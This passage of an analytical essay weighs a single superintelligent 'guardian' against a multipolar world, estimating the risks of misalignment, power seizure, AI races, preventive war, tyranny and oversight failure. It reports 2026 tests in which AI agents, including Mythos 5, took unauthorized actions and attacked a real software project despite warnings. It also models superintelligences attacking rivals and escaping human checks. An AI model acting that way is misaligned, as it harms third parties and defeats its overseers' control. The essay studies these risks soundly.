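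*Multipolar AI is Underrated* claims only that multipolar futures deserve more study, since plans for a single project carry many neglected dangers, including stagnation, power struggles inside the project and pre-emptive attacks by frightened rivals. It also lists ways to make a multipolar world work, such as providing AI as a wide range of specialized services instead of one general agent, and giving each person an AI representative bound to act in their interest. These representatives would search for partners, negotiate and check that deals were kept, which would make cooperation easier for people who want it. A multipolar trap is a harder problem, because a single large holdout can benefit from everyone else's restraint, and easier negotiation gives it no reason to join.

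One of the essay's examples supports the opposite conclusion. The essay praises seL4, a small operating-system core that secured autonomous systems against hackers in a test by DARPA, an American military research agency. Each component gets access only to what it needs, so breaking one does not break the others. The components cannot enforce these limits on each other, so the core does, and none of them can overrule it. As a model for society, seL4 is closer to a world with a small, reliable enforcer and a great deal of freedom under it than to a divided world.

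Cooperation might also become easier if people come to want more similar things. Assadi considers the possibility that many political disagreements are really about facts, which better research could resolve, and that richer people have less to gain by fighting over each extra dollar. Neither is guaranteed, and both assume minds that are as easily satisfied as humans are, which single-minded competitors would not be.

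### How likely it is, and when it is a catastrophe

Assadi argues that an evolutionary future is hard to avoid without a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or a strong defensive advantage. If it is impossible to avoid without at least one of them, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

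Even chances at each of the three steps give a probability of at least 12.5 percent. Someone 80 percent confident in each safeguard would get less than 1 percent. For the multipolar world, the first factor is 100 percent by definition, so even chances at the other two steps give 25 percent. These figures reflect only a person's beliefs, and including the chance that humanity dies out first would lower them.

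An evolutionary future counts as an existential catastrophe if it is permanent and falls drastically short of what was possible. Assadi finds this plausible because what succeeds in competition is not the same as what is good, and it would be surprising if the two always went together. The best possible future might also be many times better than a merely good one. But competition produced most of the present world, which contains a great deal that is good, and futurists disagree about what life under permanent competition would be like. A multipolar world looks very dangerous if anything far below the best possible future counts as a catastrophe, but someone content with a future as good as the present could reasonably assign a much lower risk.

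Value erosion doesn't fit a constant hazard rate. Suppose a divided world never suffers a disaster, but each century is worth 1 percent less than the one before. Its future has the same expected total value as that of a world with a 1 percent risk of extinction per century, but its probability of catastrophe is different. If losing 90 percent of value counts as an existential catastrophe, the divided world has no risk of one for 229 centuries and is then certain to have one. By then, the guardian in the running example, with its 10 percent creation risk and 0.1 percent risk per century, would have had a 28 percent chance of failing. Someone who counted only catastrophes would therefore prefer the divided world almost until it crossed the threshold, even though each century under the guardian would have a higher expected value after about the first 12.

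Real erosion would probably not proceed at a steady rate. It might stop once every trait that is a competitive disadvantage has gone, or reverse if people saw what was happening and agreed to act. People can notice erosion and respond to it, which they cannot do after extinction, but only while those who object still have enough power to act. Competition may also have changed their values before they get the chance.

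Value erosion is therefore better treated as a single long-run probability than as a rate. If the divided world has a 25 percent chance of an evolutionary future, and half of such futures are bad enough to count, the risk is 12.5 percent. Suppose that this is the divided world's only danger and that the running example's guardian would prevent it. The guardian's 10 percent creation risk is smaller, but its standing risk would raise its total risk to the same level within about 28 centuries. A safer guardian, or one created only once erosion had become visible, would do better. Waiting is less dangerous here than with engineered weapons, as long as nobody has sent out settlers whom a guardian could never catch.

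## The risk of creating the guardian

The running example uses 10 percent for the extra risk of creating a guardian, a round number chosen for the arithmetic. A real estimate has to start from the ways the attempt could go wrong. The guardian could have the wrong aims and take control anyway. It could obey its makers, who then use it to rule everyone else. A rival government could attack the project and start a war. Competition between developers could make all of these more likely, mostly by leaving less time for testing.

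### How the parts combine

Let *w* be the chance that an attack on the project leads to existential catastrophe, *a* the chance that a misaligned system takes control, and *s* the chance that the makers of an obedient system use it to seize power for good. The project has to survive its rivals, then its own machine, then its makers, so it ends well with probability

(1 − w) × (1 − a) × (1 − s)

Suppose rivals have a 20 percent chance of attacking and one attack in twenty ends in existential catastrophe, which makes *w* 1 percent. With a 10 percent chance of misalignment and a 5 percent chance of a seizure of power, the total risk is 15.4 percent. If a race doubles the chance of misalignment, the total rises to 24.8 percent. The race has no term of its own because it affects the total only through the other three risks.

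Misalignment and seizure of power are hard to reduce together. A machine that follows every order avoids misalignment but could be used to seize power. A machine that refuses wicked orders would restrain its makers, but they might be unable to correct it if its own judgment were bad. The 5 percent for *s* may be too low, since nonplus estimates a 23 percent chance of rule by a tiny group. If half of those regimes were bad enough to count as existential catastrophes, *s* would be 11.5 percent and the total 21 percent.

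### What would have happened anyway

These totals are not yet the extra risk, *e*. If other people would build superintelligence in any case, humanity faces much of the danger with or without a guardian. Call the guardian project's total risk *c* and the risk that the divided world runs in building superintelligence *b*. Then

1 − e = (1 − c) / (1 − b)

The table sets *c* to 15.4 percent, the unhurried project's figure, and uses the running example's hazard rates of 1 percent per century for the divided world and 0.1 percent for the guardian.

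| What the divided world would do | Its risk *b* | Extra risk *e* | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never build superintelligence | 0% | 15.4% | 18 centuries |
| Build it carefully | 10% | 6% | 7 centuries |
| Build it in a reckless race | 25% | −13% | The guardian is ahead from the start |

The estimate depends most on what one assumes others would do if the guardian were not built. People who agree on every danger within the guardian project can still disagree about whether it adds any risk if they disagree about this assumption.

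Developers in a race also tell themselves that "someone will build it anyway," and this belief can make itself true. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, argues that this may be happening between the United States and China. They see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and they cite research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that traces the claim that there is a race almost entirely to people associated with the United States. The US government has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips. But China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep saying that it already is.

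A guardian project could have the same effect. If it prompts others to start building, its supporters must count the resulting danger among the project's risks. The right value of *b* is the risk in a world where nobody had announced a plan to build a supreme machine, which may be much lower than the risk after the announcement.

### What experts estimate

The best-known estimates of the danger from AI come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The researchers gave a higher median estimate when the question named loss of control as the cause, although that is only one of the ways AI could cause the same disaster.

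| Who answered | Event | Probability (median for groups) |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Advances in AI cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 10% |
| AI specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
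| Toby Ord, 2020 | Unaligned AI causes existential catastrophe within a century | 10% |

Rendall and his co-authors also report that 40 percent of the researchers in the 2023 survey thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

None of these questions is conditional on superintelligence being built. Ord has explained his 10 percent as roughly a 50 percent chance that AI surpasses humanity this century, times a 20 percent chance that humanity then loses control of its future. Anyone estimating *a* for a project that does build superintelligence should use the 20 percent rather than the 10.

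*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a contest between two states and assumes a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Its main support for this figure is that between 38 and 51 percent of surveyed researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of such disasters. The figure is a sensible middle value, but it does not follow from the share of researchers who held that view, and no survey question produced it.

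The surveys also asked about AI in general, not about putting one system in charge of the world. Most of the risk they measure is therefore part of both *b* and *c*, and largely cancels out when we calculate *e*. Doubling the estimate of the danger from AI would not necessarily make the guardian look worse.

### Whether current systems stay within their limits

A guardian would have to keep to its mandate even though nobody could stop it. In 2026 several developers and outside evaluators published evidence on whether much weaker systems keep to theirs. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, August 2026) reports that a British safety evaluation found agents running on both companies' models taking unauthorized actions online. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack on Hugging Face* (Associated Press, 2026) lists further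 episodes up to late October. In one, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns about unauthorized behavior.

The most closely studied case is a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 in July. After failing at its assigned task inside a simulation, the model tried unsuccessfully to attack a real software project. The company and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published reviews on October 23. According to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026), the institute found that the model carried on even after testers told it its target was a real person, and often acknowledged that it could do harm. When Anthropic replayed the episode from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays, and three other models did so in 0 to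 13 percent.

The 83 percent figure comes from one unusual situation and provides little evidence about the model's everyday conduct. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards it uses for its general-release models, and it says its newer models are less prone to this behavior. The Associated Press notes that some critics blame careless security at the companies more than the models themselves. Mythos 5 also showed no aim of its own beyond its assigned task.

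This evidence shows that developers in 2026 could not train a capable system to respect its limits every time, even when people told it directly that it had crossed one, but it does not give a value for *a*. A guardian that pursued its task this way would be dangerous even if the task were to protect humanity. Its makers could also never test it in the situation that matters most, when it actually has supreme power.

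### Racing for a lead

Racing makes misalignment more likely by shortening the time for safety work and drawing people away from it. It also discourages rivals from working on safety together and leads them to keep their mistakes secret. A program that skips precautions may well finish first. Rendall and his co-authors cite a 2020 count of 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

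Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a race to build advanced AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's choice determines the chance of disaster. The danger grows with the number of teams and the hostility between them. It also grows when teams know more about one another's progress, because a team that can see a close rival has a reason to give up more safety.

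Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should race to build a healthy lead over China, then slow down and use part of that lead to work on alignment, and finally oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. This comes close to a plan for a guardian, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* criticizes it on three grounds. It assumes that China would not attack before the United States reached that position. It also requires the United States either to frighten China into accepting the regime or to disarm it without unacceptable consequences. Finally, it relies on the US government to use its lead for safety, whereas the Trump administration has proclaimed a goal of global AI dominance and shown little interest in alignment.

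The third criticism seems to me the hardest to answer, because it would apply to many governments. A six-month lead does nothing for safety if whoever holds it uses all six months to extend it.

Self-interest could also stop a race. In the model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a country's best choice depends on whether the potential harm from an unaligned superintelligence outweighs the winner's advantage. Suppose a country that races has an even chance of winning and a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that nothing changes if neither side races. Racing is then worthwhile only if the country values winning at more than 30 percent of what it would lose in the catastrophe.

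Governments may value it at far more than that. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. A leader who thinks defeat is nearly as bad as extinction will race even if doing so carries a very high risk of extinction.

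### Attacks to prevent a guardian

A country that expects a rival to gain permanent supremacy has a motive to strike first. Strategists call such supremacy a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning the ability to get one's way in every domain and keep that position indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Aschenbrenner's view that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly.

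Patell and Guest (2026) doubt in *Demonstrating Restraint* that such an advantage is possible, since the leader would also have to reduce the expected harm from nuclear retaliation to a bearable level. But a frightened government may attack whether or not its fears are justified. Researchers give very different estimates of how likely such an attack is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and a team at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, at the low end.

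There are good reasons for the low estimates. Many officials still regard superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not destroy a rival's program, and the two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons. But the Cuban Missile Crisis showed that a government may risk nuclear war to avoid a strategic setback. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, over which the two countries are already in dispute.

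An adversary's uncertainty may also keep it from attacking. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader is about to get one, or that the leader would use it to destroy other states. If it gives each of these an even chance, it sees only a 12.5 percent chance of being destroyed, and a little reassurance may be enough to prevent an attack. It may also hold off because it expects to catch up later.

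A project that openly aims to build a permanent guardian gives up most of this protection. Its supporters must believe that supremacy is possible, and they intend to achieve it and make it last, so a rival cannot expect to catch up later. The rival's only remaining uncertainty is how the guardian would treat it.

Promises would be hard to believe, and Patell and Guest give two reasons. First, a penalty large enough to restrain a country today, such as a damaged reputation or forfeited money, might be trivial to a country with overwhelming power. Second, intentions change, because new leaders take office and existing ones find dominance more tempting as it comes within reach. The second problem affects the makers' own citizens as much as foreign governments, and it is one reason to worry about *s*.

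They suggest that a state might instead make the feared act difficult or impossible for itself, for example by building respect for other countries' sovereignty into its AI systems. A built-in limit suits a guardian better than a promise does because it would also bind the guardian's makers. Foreign governments would need a way to check that the limit existed, but nobody yet knows how to verify the aims of such a complex system.

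Hendrycks and colleagues propose to make the threat of attack explicit and orderly. In their scheme, *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, states deter one another from seeking AI supremacy by threatening to sabotage any such project. A state might first use spies to corrupt a rival's project from inside, then turn to open cyberattacks if that failed, and bomb data centers as a last resort. The scheme resembles nuclear deterrence only loosely, because a state would use sabotage to stop a project before it succeeded rather than to retaliate after an attack.

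Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that the threat of sabotage gives a government little reason to stop its program, since it loses the program either way. Others object that AI might improve itself in days or weeks, too fast to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections put the process at months to years. They add that even a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protecting itself, which would slow it down. In their view, the pursuit of superintelligence creates the danger of war with or without their deterrence scheme.

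That last reply is persuasive, but the scheme depends on projects staying vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which shares two authors with the triple-risk paper, points out that if developers secured their systems against hackers and spies, the only remaining threat would be missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that heavy protection could look like an escalation, and they advise developers against it. But a guardian's builders would need strong protection against theft, since a stolen copy would be a rival superintelligence.

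If the deterrent works, only a joint project that all the major powers accept could build a guardian. If it fails, a country that builds one alone risks war. How much that adds to *e* depends on the share of attacks that end in existential catastrophe. Ord's figures implied about one in 550 for nuclear use. At that rate, a 20 percent chance of attack would make *w* only 0.04 percent, and even a certain attack would make it 0.2 percent. Preventive war is therefore a serious moral and political objection to a unilateral guardian, but probably a small part of its existential risk. Fear of sabotage may add more risk by making the project secretive and hasty.

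### One superintelligence or many

If superintelligence is coming anyway, the extra risk of a guardian depends largely on whether one supreme system is more dangerous than many that can check one another. In a draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that every new superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. Humanity then has a 10 percent chance of a friendly ruler if one system defeats all the others, whereas about a tenth of the systems will be friendly if there are many.

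They tentatively prefer the multipolar world. A critical mass of friendly systems might protect people, and even without one, humans might gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. They concede that war between systems could destroy humanity as a bystander, and that if such conflict were likely enough, gambling once on a single system might be safer.

The 10 percent figure is only for the thought experiment, but the argument also assumes that alignment failures are independent and that having a tenth of the systems aligned is enough to protect humanity. The table tests both assumptions for a world of 20 superintelligences. In the "mostly shared" column, there is a 10 percent chance that the whole field's methods work, in which case nine in ten systems are aligned. Otherwise, only about one in ninety is. On average, 10 percent of systems are aligned in both columns. A single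 system would have a 10 percent chance of protecting humanity in every case.

| Aligned systems needed, out of 20 | Failures independent | Failures mostly shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 28% |
| 2 | 61% | 12% |
| 3 | 32% | 10% |
| 5 | 4% | 10% |

Many systems are much safer than one if their failures are independent and humanity needs only one or two of them as allies. If it needs a quarter of them, independence makes things worse, because the share of allies in a large population will almost never rise that far above its average. If failures are mostly shared, twenty systems offer barely more protection than one unless a single ally is enough.

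Real failures are probably somewhere between the two columns. Developers learn from the same research and use similar methods. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether the leading alignment techniques would fail for the same reasons, but its analysis is exploratory and covers only a sample of them. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) found that a model's alignment behaviors tend to go together, and suggests similar training across those behaviors as one possible cause. But the gap between 83 percent and 0 to 13 percent in Anthropic's replays shows that models can respond very differently to the same situation. The British institute, however, also found other models making unauthorized attacks in simulated tests, so the fault is not limited to one model.

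Whether a friendly tenth of superintelligences could protect anyone depends on the danger. If any one system could release a catastrophic weapon, two friendly systems out of twenty would need defenses that worked against all eighteen hostile ones. Friendly systems are more useful if the danger is gradual dispossession. In the model in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), even a misaligned and greedy superintelligence cooperates as long as humans can credibly punish it for misbehaving, and friendly systems could supply the punishment. The superintelligence in the model also has a weaker reason to hold back, because if it steals everything today, it loses what people would have produced tomorrow. That reason disappears if it has no long-term stake in humanity, or if human work is no longer worth having.

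The friendly systems might also cause harm unintentionally. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which competing AI booking services make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking. Each service does what its users want, but fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables. Twenty superintelligences, each loyal to a different owner, could fall into the same kind of multipolar trap.

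### Whether many would stay many

A world with many superintelligences may not last, since the first one has a motive to disable the rest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this with three durations. *Attack time* is how long the first system needs to prepare and carry out an attack, *defense time* is how long the second needs to protect itself, and *lag* is how far the second is behind the first. A single winner emerges when

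attack time < lag + defense time

Both systems need time to develop before they can act. The model assumes that they need the same amount of time, so development time does not affect the outcome, and slow development of superintelligence does not by itself prevent a single winner. The first system is almost certain to win if the second is about 60 days behind, an attack takes about 6 days, and a defense takes about 3. If the second is 15 days behind and an attack takes 30 days, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3 percent.

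There is a provisional case that short attack times are likely, because in cyberspace, too, an attacker has to succeed only once. Heavy spending on defense may reverse the attacker's advantage.

The first system might still hold back. Suppose it values victory at *W*, a failed attack at *F* and leaving the others alone at *N*. It attacks if its chance of winning is greater than

(N − F) / (W − F)

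If an AI values victory at 100, peace at 50 and failure at 40, it attacks when it has more than a 17 percent chance of success. If failure is worth −100, because others would retaliate or refuse to trade, it needs more than a 75 percent chance. If failure is no worse than peace, any chance of success is enough.

Having more rivals also helps, because an attacker with an 80 percent chance against each has only a 33 percent chance of defeating five of them, if the contests are independent. A system that does not know whether it is the first also has reason to defend itself rather than attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not conclude that more developers would make the world safer overall, because having more of them would also make it harder for humanity to refrain from building such systems or to detect and disable the dangerous ones.

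The model leaves out bargaining. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that the usual obstacles to a deal, poor information and promises that nobody can trust, would be especially severe between humans and AI, since AI capabilities are hard to measure and people cannot easily see how AI systems reason. Superintelligences might understand one another better than we understand them, in which case the model would be too pessimistic about a multipolar world.

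If the model is roughly right, a world that builds superintelligence without a plan for a guardian may still end up with a single ruler. If there is a 60 percent chance that one system defeats the others, and a 20 percent chance that the winner is misaligned, that alone adds 12 percentage points to *b* and lowers the extra risk of the 15.4 percent guardian project to about 4 percent. The winner may also be worse than the average competitor. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention a possible "alignment tax" that would leave aligned systems slightly less capable than the rest, and a system that respects limits may be slower to attack. A guardian project that had to defeat its rivals by force would also favor capability and speed of attack over alignment and restraint in its own system.

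## How an established guardian could fail

Suppose no rival stops the project, the machine protects humanity as its makers intended, and they do not use it to rule. The one-off risk *e* is then in the past, and the remaining risk is *g*, the guardian's hazard rate for as long as it lasts. The running example sets *g* at 0.1 percent a century, which is a round number, like the 10 percent it uses for *e*.

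### What goes into the hazard rate

The rate *g* covers every existential catastrophe that could still happen under the guardian. Its size depends on what a guardian does to each kind of danger:

- It removes war between great powers, races to deploy untested technology, attacks by small groups with cheap weapons, and competition that erodes values, as far as its surveillance and enforcement reach.
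- It leaves some natural disasters, such as supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars. It also leaves hostile aliens, settlers who departed before it existed, and any plot it fails to detect in time.
- It adds the dangers of its own failure. Its aims could prove subtly wrong, it could change, somebody could capture it, or it could break down.

A guardian with badly wrong aims would do its damage at the start, so that danger counts toward *e*. The errors that count toward *g* stay hidden until circumstances change. For example, a guardian built to protect "humans" might do so well for centuries and then fail to protect descendants who live as digital minds.

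*Singleton*, a LessWrong post on world government, predicts that the risk of nuclear war would fade under a single authority. A reader replied that conflicts between states would probably become conflicts within one state, such as wars of secession and terrorism. This is a fair objection to a human world government, whose soldiers would belong to the quarreling groups, but it is weaker against a guardian with its own machines, which could stop the fighting even if the grievances remained.

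A rough calculation shows how rare the failures in the last list must be. Suppose the divided world runs a 1 percent risk per century and the guardian prevents 95 percent of it, leaving 0.05 percent. For *g* to be 0.1 percent, the dangers the guardian adds can total at most another 0.05 percent per century, or about one fatal failure every 200,000 years.

The guardian's hazard rate, *g*, depends partly on how dangerous the world would be without it. In a divided world with a 20 percent risk per century, the same guardian would leave a 1 percent risk, and keeping *g* at 0.1 percent would require it to prevent more than 99.5 percent of the danger. A guardian with a *g* of 1.05 percent would still offset a 10 percent risk from its creation within about 50 years, but humanity's chance of lasting 100 centuries would be 31 percent, compared with 81 percent if *g* were 0.1 percent.

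### Tyranny without rivals

Bostrom grants that a state can go bad as easily as a singleton, but a bad state has neighbors that limit the damage, and a singleton would have none. If the state adopts a ruinous economic system, its neighbors overtake it. They may invade or intervene, some of its people emigrate, foreign technology gradually filters in, and a more successful society nearby gives reformers something to copy.

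Ilya Somin, a law professor writing for the Cato Institute, gives examples of this outside influence. The West's example helped to bring down communism in Eastern Europe, and the democratization of Spain and Portugal probably helped to inspire Latin America's in the 1980s. The effect of such influence is hard to measure. *Singleton* raises the possibility that Britain would have democratized even faster in the nineteenth century without revolutionary France across the Channel.

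In excerpts on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan observes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long, and asks whether that was inherent in them or an accident. Germany's regime ended when it lost a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let its people live fairly normal lives after Mao died.

Caplan thinks that to last, a totalitarian regime needs successors as committed as its founders. While freer countries exist, it must let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, but what they see abroad weakens their belief in the system. A world government could raise its successors without showing them any alternative. He concludes that the great political danger is movement towards world government, and the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the succession problem.

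An AI could solve both problems for a tyrant. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, describes a dictator who leaves an AI in control of the army and the surveillance system, with orders to pursue his goals after his death. Whoever captured an established guardian would already have such an AI, with no rivals left to resist it.

In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) estimated an "unconditional probability" of 5 percent, which he quotes on Econlib, that totalitarian rule over the whole world will begin within the next millennium and "last for a thousand years or more". Spread evenly, that is about 0.5 percent a century, ten times the 0.05 percent that the running example can allow for all the risk the guardian adds.

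Caplan's figure differs from *g* because it is unconditional, meaning that he had already discounted it for the chance that no world government ever forms. If he put that chance at three in four, and thought a lasting tyranny required a world government, his figure would imply a 20 percent risk once such a government existed, or about 2 percent a century. On the other hand, some of his 5 percent may cover conquest by a tyrant, which is a danger of the divided world and belongs in *m*. He was also considering governments run by humans, and he called the number a guess.

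Caplan warned that exaggerated fear of catastrophe could lead countries to unite, and that "unification itself is the greater threat". That judgment depends as much on his view of the other dangers as on his view of tyranny. His chapter appeared in a volume that also covered AI, nanotechnology and asteroids, and he wrote afterwards that only nuclear war gave him pause. Someone who thinks a divided world runs a 20 percent risk of catastrophe per century could accept his 5 percent estimate for tyranny and still want a world authority.

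80,000 Hours reaches a similarly low figure, below 1 percent over roughly the next century, using a calculation it calls highly simplified. The figure is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist anyone who attempts permanent domination. Such resistance could make it hard for a tyrant to conquer a divided world, but it would not help once a guardian had disarmed everyone else.

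Somin guesses that, once a world government exists, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be "far less than 50 percent". Even a 5 percent chance over two centuries would be about 2.5 percent a century, which is higher than the 1 percent risk of the divided world in the running example.

He also describes a democratic world government with a 1 percent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship. He gives the risk over a century as 37 percent, but that is the chance that democracy survives. The risk over a century is 63 percent. Keeping it to 0.05 percent would require an annual chance of about one in 200,000.

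### Decay

Tyranny is frightening because it might never end, but Hanson worries that a world government might decay. In *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he asks which systems improve with age and which decay. Biospheres and industries with many competing firms keep innovating, while organisms, empires and industries with few firms tend to stagnate or die.

Software is his most relevant example, since a guardian would consist of it. As programmers add features, separate parts come to depend on each other, and each change takes more work than the last. Restructuring the code helps for a while, but people almost always end up discarding a large system and writing a new one. Legal systems grow tangled in the same way, and the Roman emperor Justinian had his simplified. A superintelligence might restructure its own code far better than human programmers do. But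 if it ever had to be completely replaced, humanity would again face part of the risk of creating a guardian.

Hanson leaves his question open, and his examples give mixed evidence on whether the risk of failure rises with age. Firms seem to die at the same rate at any age. He later added a study of premodern states by Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023), which found that a state's risk of ending rose over roughly its first two centuries and then leveled off.

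A rising hazard rate matters a great deal over long periods. A guardian with a constant rate of 0.1 percent per century has an even chance of lasting about 690 centuries. If the rate starts there but doubles every ten centuries, it passes the divided world's 1 percent per century after about 33 centuries, and the guardian has an even chance of failing within about 56.

A guardian can fail without causing an existential catastrophe. It might stop working and leave people to govern themselves again. Humanity would also survive the failure Hanson once predicted on Overcoming Bias, in which the first world government promises too much and ends badly, with many people vowing "never again".

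Suppose the running example's guardian also has a 2 percent chance per century of collapsing harmlessly, after which the world returns to a risk of 1 percent per century. Humanity's chance of lasting 100 centuries is then about 51 percent, compared with 81 percent under a guardian that never collapses and 37 percent without one. A harmless collapse would remove much of the guardian's benefit, but it would still be better than a guardian that turns bad and keeps its power. A collapse might also be harmful, because people who had not governed themselves for thousands of years would have to divide up the world's most powerful weapons in a hurry.

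Hanson later worried more about a world government that did not decay. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias, he says that existing forms of government probably would not last long if extended to the whole world, but he thinks his own proposal, "futarchy", could last much longer. Under futarchy, people choose measurable goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. If the chosen goal were to preserve the government for as long as possible while pleasing its residents, the government might be very good at preventing rivals, even as the culture it ruled drifted comfortably towards extinction.

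A superintelligent guardian would have the same problem on a larger scale, because the competence that keeps it from decaying would also preserve its mistakes.

### Keeping a machine the same for millions of years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that a guardian need not change at all. They think that once artificial general intelligence exists, it will be technically feasible to preserve a detailed statement of someone's values perfectly, and to build institutions that pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

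A guardian could plausibly preserve its aims because computers can correct copying errors. Suppose its aims fill a billion bits and it keeps nine copies. In each copy, every bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping during a year. At the end of the year, the guardian compares the copies and resets each bit to the majority value. An error survives only if the same bit flips in at least five copies in the same year. The chance of that happening to even one of the billion bits over a billion years is about one in eight billion.

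Comparing the nine copies corrects only accidental, independent errors. It does not protect against a mistake in the original, which all nine contain, or an intruder who changes all nine at once. It also does not tell the guardian how to apply its instructions to situations their authors never imagined.

The claim about institutions is harder to check. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, conceded in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* that his case was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. Finnveden and his colleagues have since made the argument in more detail, but it is still about systems nobody has built. They also claim only that lock-in is feasible, and somebody would still have to choose it and succeed.

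A guardian with fixed aims would have to govern a changing world, and some of the changes would be responses to its rule. Trivedi and colleagues argue that AI systems trained on past data run into trouble when people and other AIs adapt to them. They call this kind of optimization "self-undermining", because the harder a system exploits a pattern in people's behavior, the faster people change that behavior. For example, if a guardian detected weapon-makers by tracking purchases of laboratory equipment, they would soon stop buying it.

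The argument concerns AI systems among many independent actors, so it applies to a guardian only indirectly. A guardian could forbid some of the responses and learn about others as they happened. But its makers could test it only on behavior from before it took power. If it kept learning afterward, it would keep up with the world, but each revision could shift its aims. If it redesigned itself once a decade, keeping the total risk from a century of redesigns within 0.05 percent would require each one to carry a risk of at most one in 20,000.

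### Who would notice a fault

Human overseers might catch a bad revision if they could recognize one. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) examines a superintelligence with a narrow, constitutionally limited role in government, which people must periodically renew and may suspend or dissolve. He assumes that it sincerely tries to do its job. It still fails four of his six tests of good government (legitimacy, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and resilience) because of the inherent gap in ability between it and humans.

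His argument about accountability bears most directly on *g*, although he classes that failure as one that better technology might fix. A central bank may explain its decisions poorly, but it still has to answer to legislators, who can replace its leadership, so one check can work when another is weak. With a superintelligence, every check depends on people being able to judge its performance, and if they can't, all the checks fail together. The system might also influence the statistics people use to judge it.

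Risk could be much higher if the checks on a guardian tend to fail together. Suppose there are three checks that each miss one fault in ten. If they fail independently, one fault in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same faults, one in ten does, and the danger from undetected faults is a hundred times as great.

Overseers may also get worse with time. Trivedi and colleagues imagine radiologists who work with an AI assistant. Junior doctors learn to see what it detects, senior ones lose their unaided skill through lack of practice, and together they catch fewer of its errors. People who had relied on a guardian for centuries might be much less able to spot its mistakes than those who built it.

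Rost raises the objection that his tests come from democratic and republican political theory, so a ruler far cleverer than its subjects seems bound to fail them. He replies that the tests are not rigged, because they give mixed results for existing institutions. That is a reasonable answer, but some of the tests have little to do with survival. A guardian could lack legitimacy and still never cause an existential catastrophe. The estimate of *g* depends mainly on whether anybody can find and repair the guardian's faults.

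Repairing a guardian requires some kind of override, which a would-be tyrant could seize. Suppose a guardian that nobody can correct develops fatal faults at a rate of 0.5 percent a century. Overseers with an override repair nine in ten of these faults, but there is a 0.2 percent chance per century that somebody seizes the override and uses it to rule. The total risk is then 0.25 percent a century, half the risk without an override. If the overseers can recognize and repair only one fault in three, the total is about 0.53 percent, and humanity would be slightly safer without the override.

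Requiring several independent parties to agree, as Buterin proposes for AI chips, would make a guardian harder to capture but slower to repair, especially if one of the parties benefited from the fault.

### Diversity inside the guardian's world

Bostrom points out that a singleton need not behave like a large human bureaucracy. This weakens predictions of decay based on the history of empires or ministries, but a guardian could still have the wrong aims.

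He also suggests that a good singleton could maintain many different societies within its domain. If one stagnated, its people could learn from the others or move to them. Somin concedes that a world government might make moving easier by removing barriers to migration. He doubts that it would do so reliably, because many governments already restrict movement within their own borders, and federations such as the United States, Canada and Australia have tended to centralize over time.

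Diversity of this kind protects people from their own society's mistakes, but it protects them much less from the guardian, which could end the arrangement whenever it chose. No society inside the guardian's domain could invade it or offer refuge from it.

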